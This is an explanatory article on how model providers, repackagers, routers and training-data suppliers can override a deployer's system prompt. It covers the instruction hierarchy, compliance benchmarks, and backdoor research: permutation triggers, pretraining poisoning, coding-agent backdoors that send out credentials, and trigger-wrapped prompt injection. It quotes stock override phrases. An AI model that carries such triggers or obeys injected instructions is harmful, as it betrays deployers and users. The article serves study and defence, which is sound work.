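# How model providers and intermediaries can override a deployer's instructions to a language model

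## Who can instruct a deployed model

Many companies build services such as support chats, coding assistants and tutors on large language models, which are programs that continue text, but few of them train the model they use. The company that runs the service is the deployer. It gets its model from a model provider, an organisation that trains models and either releases their weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) or sells access to them over the internet. The deployer then writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions on what the service is for and what it must not do. Its software places these instructions before whatever the user types.

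Other companies often stand between the provider and the deployer, converting the model's files, hosting them, or relaying messages. Each of these parties can change how the service behaves, and the deployer cannot observe all the ways they can do so. An override is any means by which another party makes the service act against the deployer's instructions.

### One service and the parties behind it

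*System Prompt Hijacking via Permutation Triggers in LLM Supply Chains* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on deployed language models, using a mathematics tutor as its example. In this scenario, a provider trains a base model, and a deployer with modest resources fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller set of mathematical examples. The deployer then adds a system prompt that makes the model a tutor for students of all levels. The model gives a worked solution to a student who asks for the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5, but refuses to explain how to start a vegetable garden on a balcony because gardening lies outside a tutor's expertise.

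The provider controls the base training but does not see the fine-tuning or the students' questions. The deployer controls the fine-tuning but does not see the base training. The student cannot read or edit the system prompt. Yan and colleagues also assume that the deployer cannot see users' queries. This assumption is stricter than common practice, since a deployer whose own software relays the messages can usually log them.

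Real supply chains tend to be longer. Suppose the deployer chooses an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download and run. Providers typically release these weights at full numerical precision, and running them that way requires large machines. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that most deployable versions come from community members, who convert the weights to lower precision and publish the result in a single-file format called GGUF. These repackagers upload their files to a model hub, a public library of models. The largest hub, Hugging Face, held over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories in April 2026. Users tend to take a high download count as a sign that a file is safe. So the tutor may well run on a file that the original provider never handled.

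Other deployers rent the model from a hosting company or send requests to an API router, a service that forwards each request to one of several providers. For example, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, sent their requests through LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that puts many providers behind one interface, and reached models from Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek on Amazon's hosting service. If a deployer runs a gateway like this on its own machines, the gateway adds no new party, whereas with a commercial router another company handles every message.

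*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) sorts these parties more formally. It divides the life of a system into data, model, distribution and application layers, and distinguishes four classes of attacker by their access: outsiders with no legitimate access, insiders such as compromised data annotators, supply-chain intermediaries such as hub operators and maintainers of software libraries, and end users. This scheme helps to place intermediaries, which control files in transit between development and use. But none of the four classes describes a provider that, as an organisation, acts against its own customers, which is how the attack in the tutoring scenario starts.

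### What the model receives

The tutor's software stores a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled with a role: "system" for the deployer's instructions, "user" for the student's messages, and "assistant" for the model's replies. The model receives these messages as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Fogel and colleagues write that language models have "no native understanding of conversational roles".

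A small program called a chat template bridges the gap. If a conversation is a list of pairs (r₁, c₁), …, (rₖ, cₖ), where r is a role and c the text of a message, the template T turns the whole list into the one text that the model reads. For the tutor it works like this:

1. The template writes a marker that opens a system message, then the deployer's instructions, then a marker that closes the message.
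2. It does the same for the student's question, with the marker for a user.
3. It writes the marker that opens the assistant's turn and stops, so that the likeliest continuation is an answer.
4. The software adds the model's answer to the list, and at the student's next question the template runs again over the full conversation.

The markers differ between model families such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral. A model that receives the wrong ones performs worse or fails.

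So only a few tokens in a long sequence separate the deployer's rules from the student's question. The model has no other evidence of who wrote what, so whoever writes the final sequence can present any text as a system message. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) treats correct labelling as a security requirement because once software labels text as privileged, the model's training gives that text more influence, whatever its true origin.

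### A learned priority

Early chat models often gave a system prompt no more weight than any other text in their input. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared this to an operating system in which every instruction runs in kernel mode, with full access to the machine. Working at OpenAI, they trained a model to prioritize system messages first, then user messages, then the output of tools such as web search. The model should still follow a lower-ranking instruction if it is consistent with the higher ones. For example, a car-selling bot should switch to Spanish if a customer asks, but should not comply if the customer tells it to ignore previous instructions and sell a car for one dollar.

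Wallace and colleagues trained the model on two kinds of examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels of the hierarchy, and trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. The method raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's robustness by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on types of attack that the training had left out. Only describing the hierarchy in the system prompt worked much less well. The researchers still expected their models to be vulnerable to powerful attacks.

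OpenAI has since added a level. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, use the order system, developer, user, tool, where the system level belongs to the provider and the developer level to the company that builds the application. In that vocabulary the tutor's instructions rank second. They also state the rule exactly. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set that the i-th role, counting from the top, would accept. Then

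Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection contains at least one response, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

A rule that allows the tutor to discuss only mathematics leaves many possible responses. A request for Spanish narrows them to mathematics in Spanish. No permitted response would satisfy a request for gardening advice, so the tutor disregards that request.

This is a specification, however, and no component of a running model computes these sets. An operating system checks permissions in code and denies unauthorized access however the request is phrased. In a language model, the system prompt shifts the probabilities of the next tokens, as does everything else in the sequence, and training has only taught the model to give some parts more weight than others. After testing one of the first models with this training, the security researcher Johann Rehberger wrote in *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy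 in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini* (July 2024, quoted by Willison) that system instructions are "still not a security boundary".

### How well current models keep to it

Models have since improved a great deal, though unevenly. In early 2025, *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six leading models and found that separating system and user messages did not reliably establish which took priority, even in simple conflicts about formatting. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported 99.99% robustness when users tried to override higher-ranking instructions, and 99.79% when the hostile instruction arrived in outside content such as a web page.

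Most deployers do not use the strongest model, and the spread between models is wide. McCauley and colleagues ran 2,323 conflict scenarios five times on each of 32 model configurations. Some scenarios set the user against the system prompt. In others, an instruction in a tool's output contradicted the user's task. Overall compliance ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. A few of the results:

| Model | System prompt kept against user | User's task kept against tool output |
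|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 (medium reasoning) | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (reasoning) | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B-A22B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

The same models passed 96.6% and 98.3% of control tasks that contained no conflict, so a general inability to do the tasks does not explain the failures. Open-weight models did worse than closed ones, averaging 78.6% against 88.7% on the system prompt and 55.5% against 79.3% on tool output. Models kept to permitted topics in about 93.8% of cases but obeyed a ban on all tool calls in only 53.2%.

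The wording of a system prompt can help a model resist attempts to override it. When McCauley and colleagues added clauses telling the model to disregard such attempts, average compliance with the system prompt rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. A stricter version that also dictated the exact refusal scored 85.0%. That drop is hard to interpret because a model that kept the original rule but refused in its own words counted as failing.

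For some models, the system prompt may be the wrong place for a rule. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of opposing instructions, once with one instruction in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, and once with both in the user's message. If the system prompt carries authority, an instruction placed there should win more often than the results with both in the user's message would predict. This happened for three models, most clearly Gemma-4-31B. For two Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B, the system prompt's instruction won less often than predicted, and for the remaining two models the placement had no effect.

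High average scores also don't measure how well a model resists a persistent attacker. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts that a second model kept making harder, and average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. In one test, which closely resembles the tutoring service, the prompt contains the answer to a mathematics problem and the user tries to extract it. The trained model resisted 99% of the time. But paid testers who could refine their attacks, averaging 52 attempts per task, succeeded on 11.7% of tasks (down from 36.2% before the training). The results for GPT-6 Astra show a similar gap. The security firm Gray Swan estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts per scenario would succeed. That would be about 0.6% per attempt if attempts were independent and equally strong, which they probably are not.

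A deployer can catch some of the remaining failures by having a second model check the replies. In Guo and colleagues' test, an output monitor cut the testers' success rate to 7.1%. But the second model must also apply the correct order of priority between instructions. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that models acting as judges often preferred answers that followed the user's instructions and violated the system prompt. On a subset of examples with many such conflicts, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing.

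### Injection, jailbreak, backdoor, override

All of these measurements concern text from users or tools, which rank below the deployer. A deployer's instructions can also be defeated in other ways, and the terms for these are used loosely. Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM in the Middle* that researchers often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. The distinction is useful because the two attacks defeat rules set by different parties.

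Prompt injection is text that a model reads as input but obeys as an instruction, against the wishes of whoever set its task. Suppose a student uploads a worksheet to an AI tutor, and the worksheet's publisher has hidden an instruction in it for any AI system to recommend the publisher's paid course. The injection works if the tutor recommends the course. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the text comes from a third party. In direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile instruction.

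A jailbreak targets the safety behaviour that the provider trained into the model. For example, a student jailbreaks the tutor if they get it to write a phishing email by telling it that its "safe mode" is off. Wallace and colleagues point out that a jailbreak often does not conflict with any instruction in the prompt.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model or its files and that appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger. In Yan and colleagues' scenario, the tutor answers the gardening question in full if the message contains several agreed words in a fixed order, and refuses if one is missing. To show that the planted trigger does more than ordinary direct injection, they compare it with a plain request to ignore the system prompt. Anyone may find a working injection or jailbreak by trial and error, but a well-made backdoor works only for people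 who know the trigger.

Override is the broadest of the four terms and the only one defined by whose instructions are not followed. Suppose a router, while passing the tutor's system prompt to the model, adds an instruction to recommend a sponsor's textbooks despite the deployer's ban on advertising. This overrides the deployer even though nobody has tricked the model, which follows the system prompt it received. A successful injection or backdoor is also an override when it breaks the deployer's instructions. The phishing email is a less clear case, because if the deployer's instructions did not cover such requests, the student broke only the provider's rules. An override need not be hostile, since a provider also overrides the deployer when it blocks a dangerous request that the deployer had allowed.

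### Four points of access

A provider or intermediary can override a deployer's instructions without a cleverly written prompt, because it has access to something the model depends on. The four possible points of access are the weights, the files shipped with them, the path of requests and replies, and the provider's own servers.

Whoever trains the weights can change almost anything about the model's behaviour, but only before release. The provider of a downloadable model never sees the tutor's system prompt or traffic, so any behaviour it plants must work under instructions it does not know and survive fine-tuning it does not control. The deployer has all of the model's billions of parameters and can test it for as long as it likes, but it lacks the training data and cannot tell by inspecting the parameters which input would trigger unusual behaviour.

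Repackagers and hubs handle the model files after release. A repackager can leave the weights untouched and alter the chat template, which then runs at every request. The repackager doesn't see the deployer's traffic. This kind of override is the easiest for the deployer to check, because the template is readable text in a file on its own machine and can be compared with the provider's original. Few deployers make that comparison. Fogel and colleagues observe that users generally take the template for a formatting layer, and that a developer who trusts the download source has no incentive to inspect it.

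A router between the deployer's application and the model can normally read the system prompt, the student's question and the reply, because it must process a request to forward it. It can change any of them, or send the request to a cheaper model than the one the deployer ordered. The deployer sees only what it sent and what came back. A company that hosts open-weight models has even more control, because it also chooses which copy of the weights and which template to use.

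A deployer that builds on a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra never has a copy of the model. The provider sees all the traffic that reaches its servers, and can change the weights, the template and the instructions that rank above the deployer's. It can also add other software around the model. OpenAI runs classifiers in production and monitors all of Astra's tool-using work for customers. Its published jailbreak tests measure the model without these safeguards, so the results describe a somewhat different system from the one the deployer buys. The deployer can read the provider's documents, including any published rules on whose instructions prevail, and can study the model's replies. If the provider makes a change without announcing it, a difference in the replies may be the only sign the deployer gets.

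## Hidden triggers trained into a base model

To attack the mathematics tutor, the provider must plant its override in the model's weights before release. Yan and colleagues call this attack SHIP, short for system prompt hijacking via permutation triggers. *ASPIRER* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, October 2024), an earlier version of this work, describes the goal as making a model "act contrary to the system prompt" whenever the trigger appears.

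### From the provider to the user

In the tutoring scenario, the provider and a user cooperate against the deployer, who fine-tunes the model without knowing about the trigger. The user, who may have bought the trigger, scatters its words through a request that the system prompt forbids, and the model answers.

SHIP's output depends on what the user asks, whereas many older backdoors force one fixed output, such as a set phrase or a link. The same SHIP trigger could therefore make the mathematics tutor give gardening advice and a time-management coach give a bread recipe. In one demonstration, Yan and colleagues used a model in which they had planted a trigger to override ethics rules. They gave it a new system prompt that forbade it to reveal confidential information. When the request contained the trigger, the model printed a close paraphrase of that system prompt.

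A buyer of a trigger might want restricted content, or free use of a service that someone else pays for. Yan and colleagues compare the scenario to the SolarWinds and CCleaner breaches, in which attackers hid malicious code in software from trusted vendors. Those vendors were victims too, and an honest provider could likewise release a poisoned model if an intruder or an employee had tampered with its training. Yan and colleagues assume a market in triggers but give no example of a real sale.

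### Several words in a fixed order

If a backdoor's trigger is a single rare word, a filter can spot it, but if the word is common, ordinary users will set off the backdoor by accident. When Yan and colleagues used "a" as the trigger, clean accuracy (the share of ordinary requests that the model handled correctly) was 0%.

Their permutation trigger combines several words and requires a particular order. Let the trigger be the sequence s = (σ₁, …, σₙ) of n different words, and let the user's message be the sequence of words t₁, …, tₘ. The trigger is present if there are positions

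1 ≤ i₁ < i₂ < … < iₙ ≤ m such that the word at position iₖ is σₖ, for every k from 1 to n.

In other words, the words of the trigger s must all appear in the message in order, but they need not be adjacent. If the trigger is A, B, C, a message with A near the start, B in the middle and C at the end activates it. A message with only A and B, or with all three in the order A, C, B, should not activate it.

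Yan and colleagues argue that this makes common words usable, since an accidental match becomes unlikely. How unlikely depends on the words. If a message happens to contain three given words once each, in random order, the order will be right one time in six. Longer messages offer more chances because they repeat common words. Under the definition, these accidental matches would be correct activations, so a test that counts only responses to wrong triggers would miss them.

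### Training against near misses

A model needs more than examples of the correct trigger to learn such an exact condition, so Yan and colleagues trained on three kinds of examples at once, minimising a weighted sum of the errors. The first kind pairs ordinary requests with the model's normal replies, which preserves its usual behaviour. The second pairs requests containing the correct trigger with replies that ignore the system prompt. The third pairs requests containing an incomplete or wrongly ordered trigger with normal replies.

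The near misses turn out to be essential. Yan and colleagues measured the false trigger rate, the share of invalid triggers that activate the backdoor anyway, with and without them:

| Near misses included in training | False trigger rate |
|---|---|
| None | 87.27% |
| Missing words only | 21.70% |
| Wrong order only | 10.12% |
| Both | 0.00% |

The attack success rate, the share of correctly triggered requests that got the forbidden answer, stayed around 99% throughout. So a model trained without near misses responds reliably to the full trigger, but it also responds to most fragments of it.

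The number of possible near misses grows quickly with the length of the trigger. A full set of n words has n! − 1 wrong orders. For each smaller number k, there are C(n,k) ways to choose k of the words and k! ways to arrange them. An exhaustive method therefore needs

(n! − 1) + Σ C(n,k) k!, summed over k from 1 to n − 1.

Yan and colleagues propose a shortcut that keeps the n(n − 1)/2 sequences with two words swapped, the n sequences with one word missing and the rest in order, and the n single words. The total is n(n − 1)/2 + 2n.

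| Words in the trigger | Exhaustive method | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 + 9 = 14 | 3 + 6 = 9 |
| 4 | 23 + 40 = 63 | 6 + 8 = 14 |
| 5 | 119 + 205 = 324 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

With the trigger A, B, C, the shortcut covers ACB, BAC, CBA, AB, AC, BC, A, B and C. It leaves out BCA, CAB, BA, CA and CB. Yan and colleagues tested triggers of three and four words, and the saving is small at those lengths. They kept the number of training samples per pass fixed, so the shortcut reduced the variety of near misses but not the amount of training.

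To prove that the shortcut is adequate, they argue that a chain of single steps, each a swap or a removal, leads from the correct sequence to any wrong one. This is a fact about sets of sequences, and it doesn't show that a neural network trained to reject every single step will also reject two steps in a row, as the attacker needs. Whether the shortcut works therefore has to be tested by experiment. The definitions also contain a slip. The formal condition for a wrong order is that some word stands directly before another that should precede it, and every wrong order satisfies that. Read literally, the first group contains all n! − 1 wrong orders, and the shortcut would need 11 examples for three words and 31 for four.

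### Results before and after the deployer's fine-tuning

In the experiment on topic limits, Yan and colleagues took 46 system prompts from a public collection. For each one, GPT-3.5 wrote 30 requests within the service's topic and 30 outside it, with suitable replies. The attacker trained the model with the 25 educational and entertainment prompts. The deployer's fine-tuning and the final test used the remaining 21, so the planted behaviour had to carry over to system prompts the attacker had never used. The deployer's examples contained no planted triggers and showed the model answering requests on its topic and declining the others.

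The researchers planted the trigger in five released models, each with fewer than 10 billion parameters, instead of training base models from scratch. They used GPT-3.5 to judge whether each reply matched a reference answer in meaning. The table gives results for the shortcut, with rare strings of letters as the trigger words. Each cell shows the percentage before and after the deployer's fine-tuning.

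| Model | Success, three words | False triggers, three words | Success, four words | False triggers, four words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 99.50 → 97.00 | 0.00 → 1.80 | 98.50 → 99.50 | 0.00 → 3.04 |
| Neural-chat | 94.53 → 89.05 | 0.45 → 7.17 | 97.50 → 95.00 | 0.00 → 2.17 |
| Gemma | 99.50 → 98.00 | 1.04 → 2.70 | 97.00 → 90.50 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Llama-2 | 92.04 → 92.04 | 6.73 → 14.35 | 94.00 → 81.82 | 14.35 → 20.69 |
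| Phi-3 | 98.01 → 88.06 | 0.45 → 9.42 | 98.00 → 93.50 | 0.43 → 22.17 |

The backdoor survived fine-tuning. Average success fell from 96.7% to 92.8% with three words and from 97.0% to 92.1% with four. Its precision suffered more, as the average false trigger rate rose from 1.7% to 7.1% with three words and from 3.0% to 9.6% with four. Yan and colleagues suggest that a model easily retains the simple rule "always answer" but has more difficulty retaining the exceptions to it. That fits the figures, though they did not test it separately. They apply the same explanation to cases where success rose after fine-tuning, but Mistral's rise with four words was about two replies in a test of 200.

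Llama-2 with four words had the weakest result, at 81.82% success and 20.69% false triggers. Some of those false triggers may have had little to do with the trigger. After fine-tuning, this model handled only 87.32% of clean requests correctly, and half of the clean requests were off topic. If most of its errors were on off-topic requests, it answered roughly a quarter of them without a trigger. A plain instruction to ignore the system prompt also worked 20% of the time, so a backdoor is less useful to a buyer, who can sometimes get off-topic answers without it.

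The shortcut did about as well as the exhaustive method here. After fine-tuning, the exhaustive method's false trigger rate averaged 8.5% with three words and 8.0% with four. But Yan and colleagues describe the invalid triggers in their test as "randomly selected deviated training cases", so it is unclear how often the shortcut models were tested on arrangements missing from their training. The published sample replies include three to such arrangements, apparently from a model trained with the shortcut. The model refused all three, which is encouraging but only anecdotal evidence for the method.

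A second experiment replaced topic limits with ethics rules, such as avoiding content that could cause physical or psychological harm. The harmful requests came from a 2023 competition on finding hidden and harmful behaviour in language models. The attacker trained on system prompts for seven categories of harm, and the deployer used five differently worded prompts. Yan and colleagues report average success rates after fine-tuning of 98.16% for three trigger words and 93.14% for four.

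Those two averages, the paper's headline figures, match the table entries for the exhaustive method, not for the shortcut that the paper presents as its main technical advance. The shortcut averages about 94.7% and 90.5%, so the attack still works in the large majority of cases, though on ethics rules its success rate was about three points lower than the exhaustive method's. False triggers stayed below 1% with either method. Clean accuracy was close to 100%, which is easier to reach than it sounds because the clean requests in this test were harmful and the correct reply was a single standard refusal.

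One trigger could also defeat both kinds of rule at once. In a combined test on three models, the trigger worked 96% to 100% of the time after fine-tuning. General ability changed little. Mistral's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 60.1 to 57.56 after the poisoning and rose to 58.37 after the deployer's fine-tuning. A deployer would not find the lower score suspicious unless it knew the unpoisoned model's score.

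### How far these results reach

The five main models date from 2023 and 2024, and all are small by current standards. Yan and colleagues added three more of similar size, with similar results. For about $140 per run, they also trained the trigger into GPT-3.5, a much stronger model for its time. The trigger had a success rate of 97.75% against topic limits and 98.01% against ethics rules. This is evidence that a commercial model could acquire the trigger, but they report no later fine-tuning by a deployer, so it doesn't show that the trigger would survive it. None of the models had the thorough training in instruction priority that leading models now receive. Such training might not help, because the attacker is the provider, who runs the training and could build in an exception.

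The plain instruction to ignore the system prompt almost never worked on most of the models, and Yan and colleagues conclude that a user would need to buy the trigger. But that instruction was one fixed sentence, and real attackers revise their attempts, as the paid testers in Guo and colleagues' study did with some success. A fairer estimate of the trigger's value would compare it with what a user without the trigger could achieve by repeatedly revising their prompts.

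Common words make a trigger harder to notice but also less exact. Yan and colleagues tried two sets of three everyday words on Mistral, and between 15% and 18% of invalid triggers activated the backdoor, both before and after fine-tuning. Clean accuracy was 100% for one of the sets, so a general failure to follow the system prompt can't explain the misfires. The near-zero false trigger rates in the main results come from rare strings, which a person reading the logs would find odd. Adverbs and verbs did better than the everyday words, with false trigger rates of about 6% or less. Even at that rate, a deployer may investigate if its tutoring model occasionally answers a forbidden question for a student who doesn't know the trigger.

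### Ordered and unordered triggers

Splitting a trigger into parts predates SHIP. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, placed one trigger word in the instruction part of a prompt and another in the input part, and trained the model to misbehave only when both were present. They too used near misses, which they called negative samples. If each of n parts of the prompt can hold only its own trigger word, there are 2ⁿ − 2 incomplete combinations to rule out. In one test, on a model that labelled the emotion in short messages, the attack's success rate reached 100% with a false trigger rate below 2.06%.

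The composite design aims at a fixed result, such as a chosen label or a sentence added to the reply, and it assumes that the attacker can reach every part of the prompt that holds a trigger word. SHIP's user can write only in the user's message. Yan and colleagues therefore compared their ordered trigger with a version of the composite trigger that works when all the words appear anywhere in the input. Again they used Mistral and the two sets of everyday words:

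| Trigger | Success before fine-tuning | Success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| First set, ordered | 91.97% | 89.05% |
| First set, unordered | 70.09% | 0.00% |
| Second set, ordered | 99.30% | 95.77% |
| Second set, unordered | 86.10% | 73.75% |

Fine-tuning weakens a backdoor more when its trigger words can appear in any order, probably because those words often occur together in harmless training text, followed by a normal reply. Each such example weakens the backdoor. The words appear in a specific order less often, so fewer ordinary examples weaken a backdoor that requires that order. The effect is stronger for single-word triggers. All six that Yan and colleagues tested fell to a 0% success rate after fine-tuning.

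This is good evidence that order helps when the trigger consists of common words, but weaker evidence against Huang and colleagues' composite design, because the comparison did not spread the trigger words across different parts of the prompt. The comparison also covered only one model and two sets of words, and the unordered trigger's result after fine-tuning varied from 0% to nearly 74% between the two sets.

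### Longer and broader fine-tuning

Whether SHIP survives depends on what the deployer does to the model, and the deployer did rather little in these experiments. The topic-limit data paired 21 system prompts with 30 requests each, for about 630 examples, and the ethics test paired five system prompts with 25 harmful requests each, for 125. When Yan and colleagues ran the deployer's fine-tuning for twice as many passes as the poisoning, SHIP's success rate on Mistral was still 94.5%, but the extra passes reused the same small dataset.

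A more demanding test came in October 2026. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied models that developers turn into coding agents, which edit and run software by themselves. The supplied model contained a backdoor that made the agent issue a command to send out private credentials when a certain comment appeared in the code. The developer then fine-tuned it on 5,000 clean records of completed tasks. After that came reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Success rates on 100 triggered inputs were as follows:

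| Model size | As supplied | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Substantial fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor's effect, but reinforcement learning barely reduced what remained. One plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning on clean tasks never produces the situation that triggers the behaviour, so it never penalises it. Zhan and colleagues do not identify the mechanism.

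The remaining 7% success rate can still do harm. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Zhan and colleagues also showed that an attacker who expects the fine-tuning can prepare for it by training the poisoned model further before release. This raised the final success rate from 20% to 76% on the 7-billion-parameter model and from 8% to 36% on the 30-billion-parameter one. They had no access to the developer's data, but they knew what kind of task the developer had in mind.

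The original 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of the tasks in a standard software benchmark, while the poisoned versions, as supplied, solved about 5% to 7%. A developer who ran the benchmark before building on the model would have seen that something was wrong. The benchmark would not have exposed the smaller poisoned models, because their clean versions solved none of the tasks.

Other results fall between these and SHIP's. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor, triggered by input length, that makes the model reveal its system prompt. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. The model scored 91.55% on sorting, against 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so its performance did not reveal the backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) uses a longer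 course of clean training, first on the task whose data had been poisoned and then on programming and mathematics. Yan and colleagues did not test SHIP under a comparable change of task.

Several differences could explain why SHIP kept over 90% of its strength while Zhan and colleagues' basic backdoor lost at least four fifths. The developer in Zhan and colleagues' experiment fine-tuned on far more data. SHIP also requires the model to answer a question, which it routinely does, whereas the coding backdoor requires one specific and unusual command. No experiment has separated these causes. The safest assumption for a deployer is that light fine-tuning on a narrow topic offers little protection against a planted trigger, and that heavier fine-tuning offers substantial protection but not enough to rely on.

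### Poison from data suppliers

A provider may not know about a backdoor in its own model. Providers train on text from the public web and often buy examples for later training from contractors. Anyone who supplies any of this data can try to plant a trigger without direct access to the weights.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how much poisoned training data it takes to plant a backdoor. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document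 contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then a run of random tokens. A successful backdoor would make the model produce gibberish after the phrase.

One hundred poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 already meant visibly damaged output, and the poisoned models ended training with increases above 200.

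A backdoor that produces gibberish could disrupt a deployer's service, but it would not override the deployer's instructions by, for example, getting a tutor to answer forbidden questions. Anthropic calls the tested behaviours low-stakes and notes that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for harder goals such as bypassing safety rules. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training. In a related experiment on a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, the effect slowly wore off when they continued training on clean text. They did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

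Another experiment in the same study is more relevant to deployers. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, but included some examples in which a trigger phrase followed the request and the model complied. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A contractor who writes fine-tuning data could plant such examples. The researchers acknowledge that how easily an attacker could get this kind of access is less well studied than the poisoning of web pages.

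In an October 2026 follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues directly tested whether a backdoor survives later training on clean data. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, up to 0.1% of it poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into command-line agents. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. When the trigger was an ordinary type of file path, the attack succeeded at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the rate for the largest model was only 10.5%.

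So a backdoor planted through web text can survive clean later training, and within this range larger models were more vulnerable. But the attack used far more than 250 documents, since a share of 0.1% is about 500,000 documents in this setup. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500 and used the rare string, the attack worked on 1.4% of prompts. This figure again counts a prompt if any of 32 tries succeeded, and it comes from a single training run. The earlier study's "near-constant number" therefore seems to apply to simple behaviours measured before the later stages of training. Half a million documents is a lot for an outsider to place, but it may be possible. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that tampering with Wikipedia alone could poison about 0.27% of one widely used training set.

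A malicious provider can plant a hidden trigger much more easily than a data supplier can. The provider decides how often the model sees the trigger in training, can add as many near misses (inputs that resemble the trigger but should not activate it) as it needs, and can test the result before release. A data supplier has to guess how the provider will filter the data and train the model, and cannot tell whether the attack worked until the model is released. The supplier's advantages are that the poisoned data affects every deployer of the model and that an honest provider takes the blame.

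### Searching for text with the weights

Anyone who can download a model can search for text that overrides its instructions, without training a trigger into it. They choose a reply that the system prompt forbids, then use the weights to calculate how small changes to the input would alter the probability of that reply. A program replaces pieces of the input, keeps the changes that make the reply more likely, and repeats. A person trying to jailbreak a chatbot by hand does something similar, but sees only the replies and can't measure whether a change made the forbidden one more likely.

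Defenders use the same calculation to search for planted triggers. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) note in *From Poisoned to Aware* that it works only in simple cases or gives imprecise results, because language models are so complex. SHIP's trigger would be hard to find, probably mainly because of the training against near misses. Finding two of the three words gives little sign that the search is close. Yan and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the fixed word order, but three known words can be arranged in only six ways.

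An attacker has an easier task than a defender because the attacker can use any text that works. The attacker's main difficulty is the deployer's fine-tuning. If the deployer keeps its fine-tuned weights private, the attacker has to search for that text on the public base model and hope it still works on the fine-tuned version, under a system prompt the attacker may not know. The system prompt is the only obstacle when the deployer runs a popular open-weight model unchanged.

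## Triggers hidden in documents and backdoors that use tools

SHIP works only if the user knows the trigger and wants to break the deployer's rules. But an attacker can also put a trigger in text that the model reads and the user did not write, such as web pages, uploaded files and search results. The user then doesn't have to cooperate and is usually the victim. An agent can do more harm because it can use tools to run commands, change files or send messages, and it can give away a password before anyone reads its reply.

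### A backdoor for prompt injection

Providers have made ordinary prompt injection harder by training models to give little weight to instructions in outside text. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed that a backdoor can undo this protection. The attacker adds poisoned examples to the data a developer uses to teach a model to follow instructions.

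Each poisoned example contains an ordinary instruction, then a different instruction with the trigger on either side, and then the original instruction again. The sample reply answers only the instruction between the triggers. If u is the user's instruction and d is an instruction hidden in a document, the model M should learn that

M(x) = a response to d if triggers surround d in the input x, and a response to u otherwise.

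Because the instructions in the poisoned examples are harmless, the model learns to obey any instructions between the triggers rather than to carry out a particular attack. The author of a web page can decide much later what to put there.

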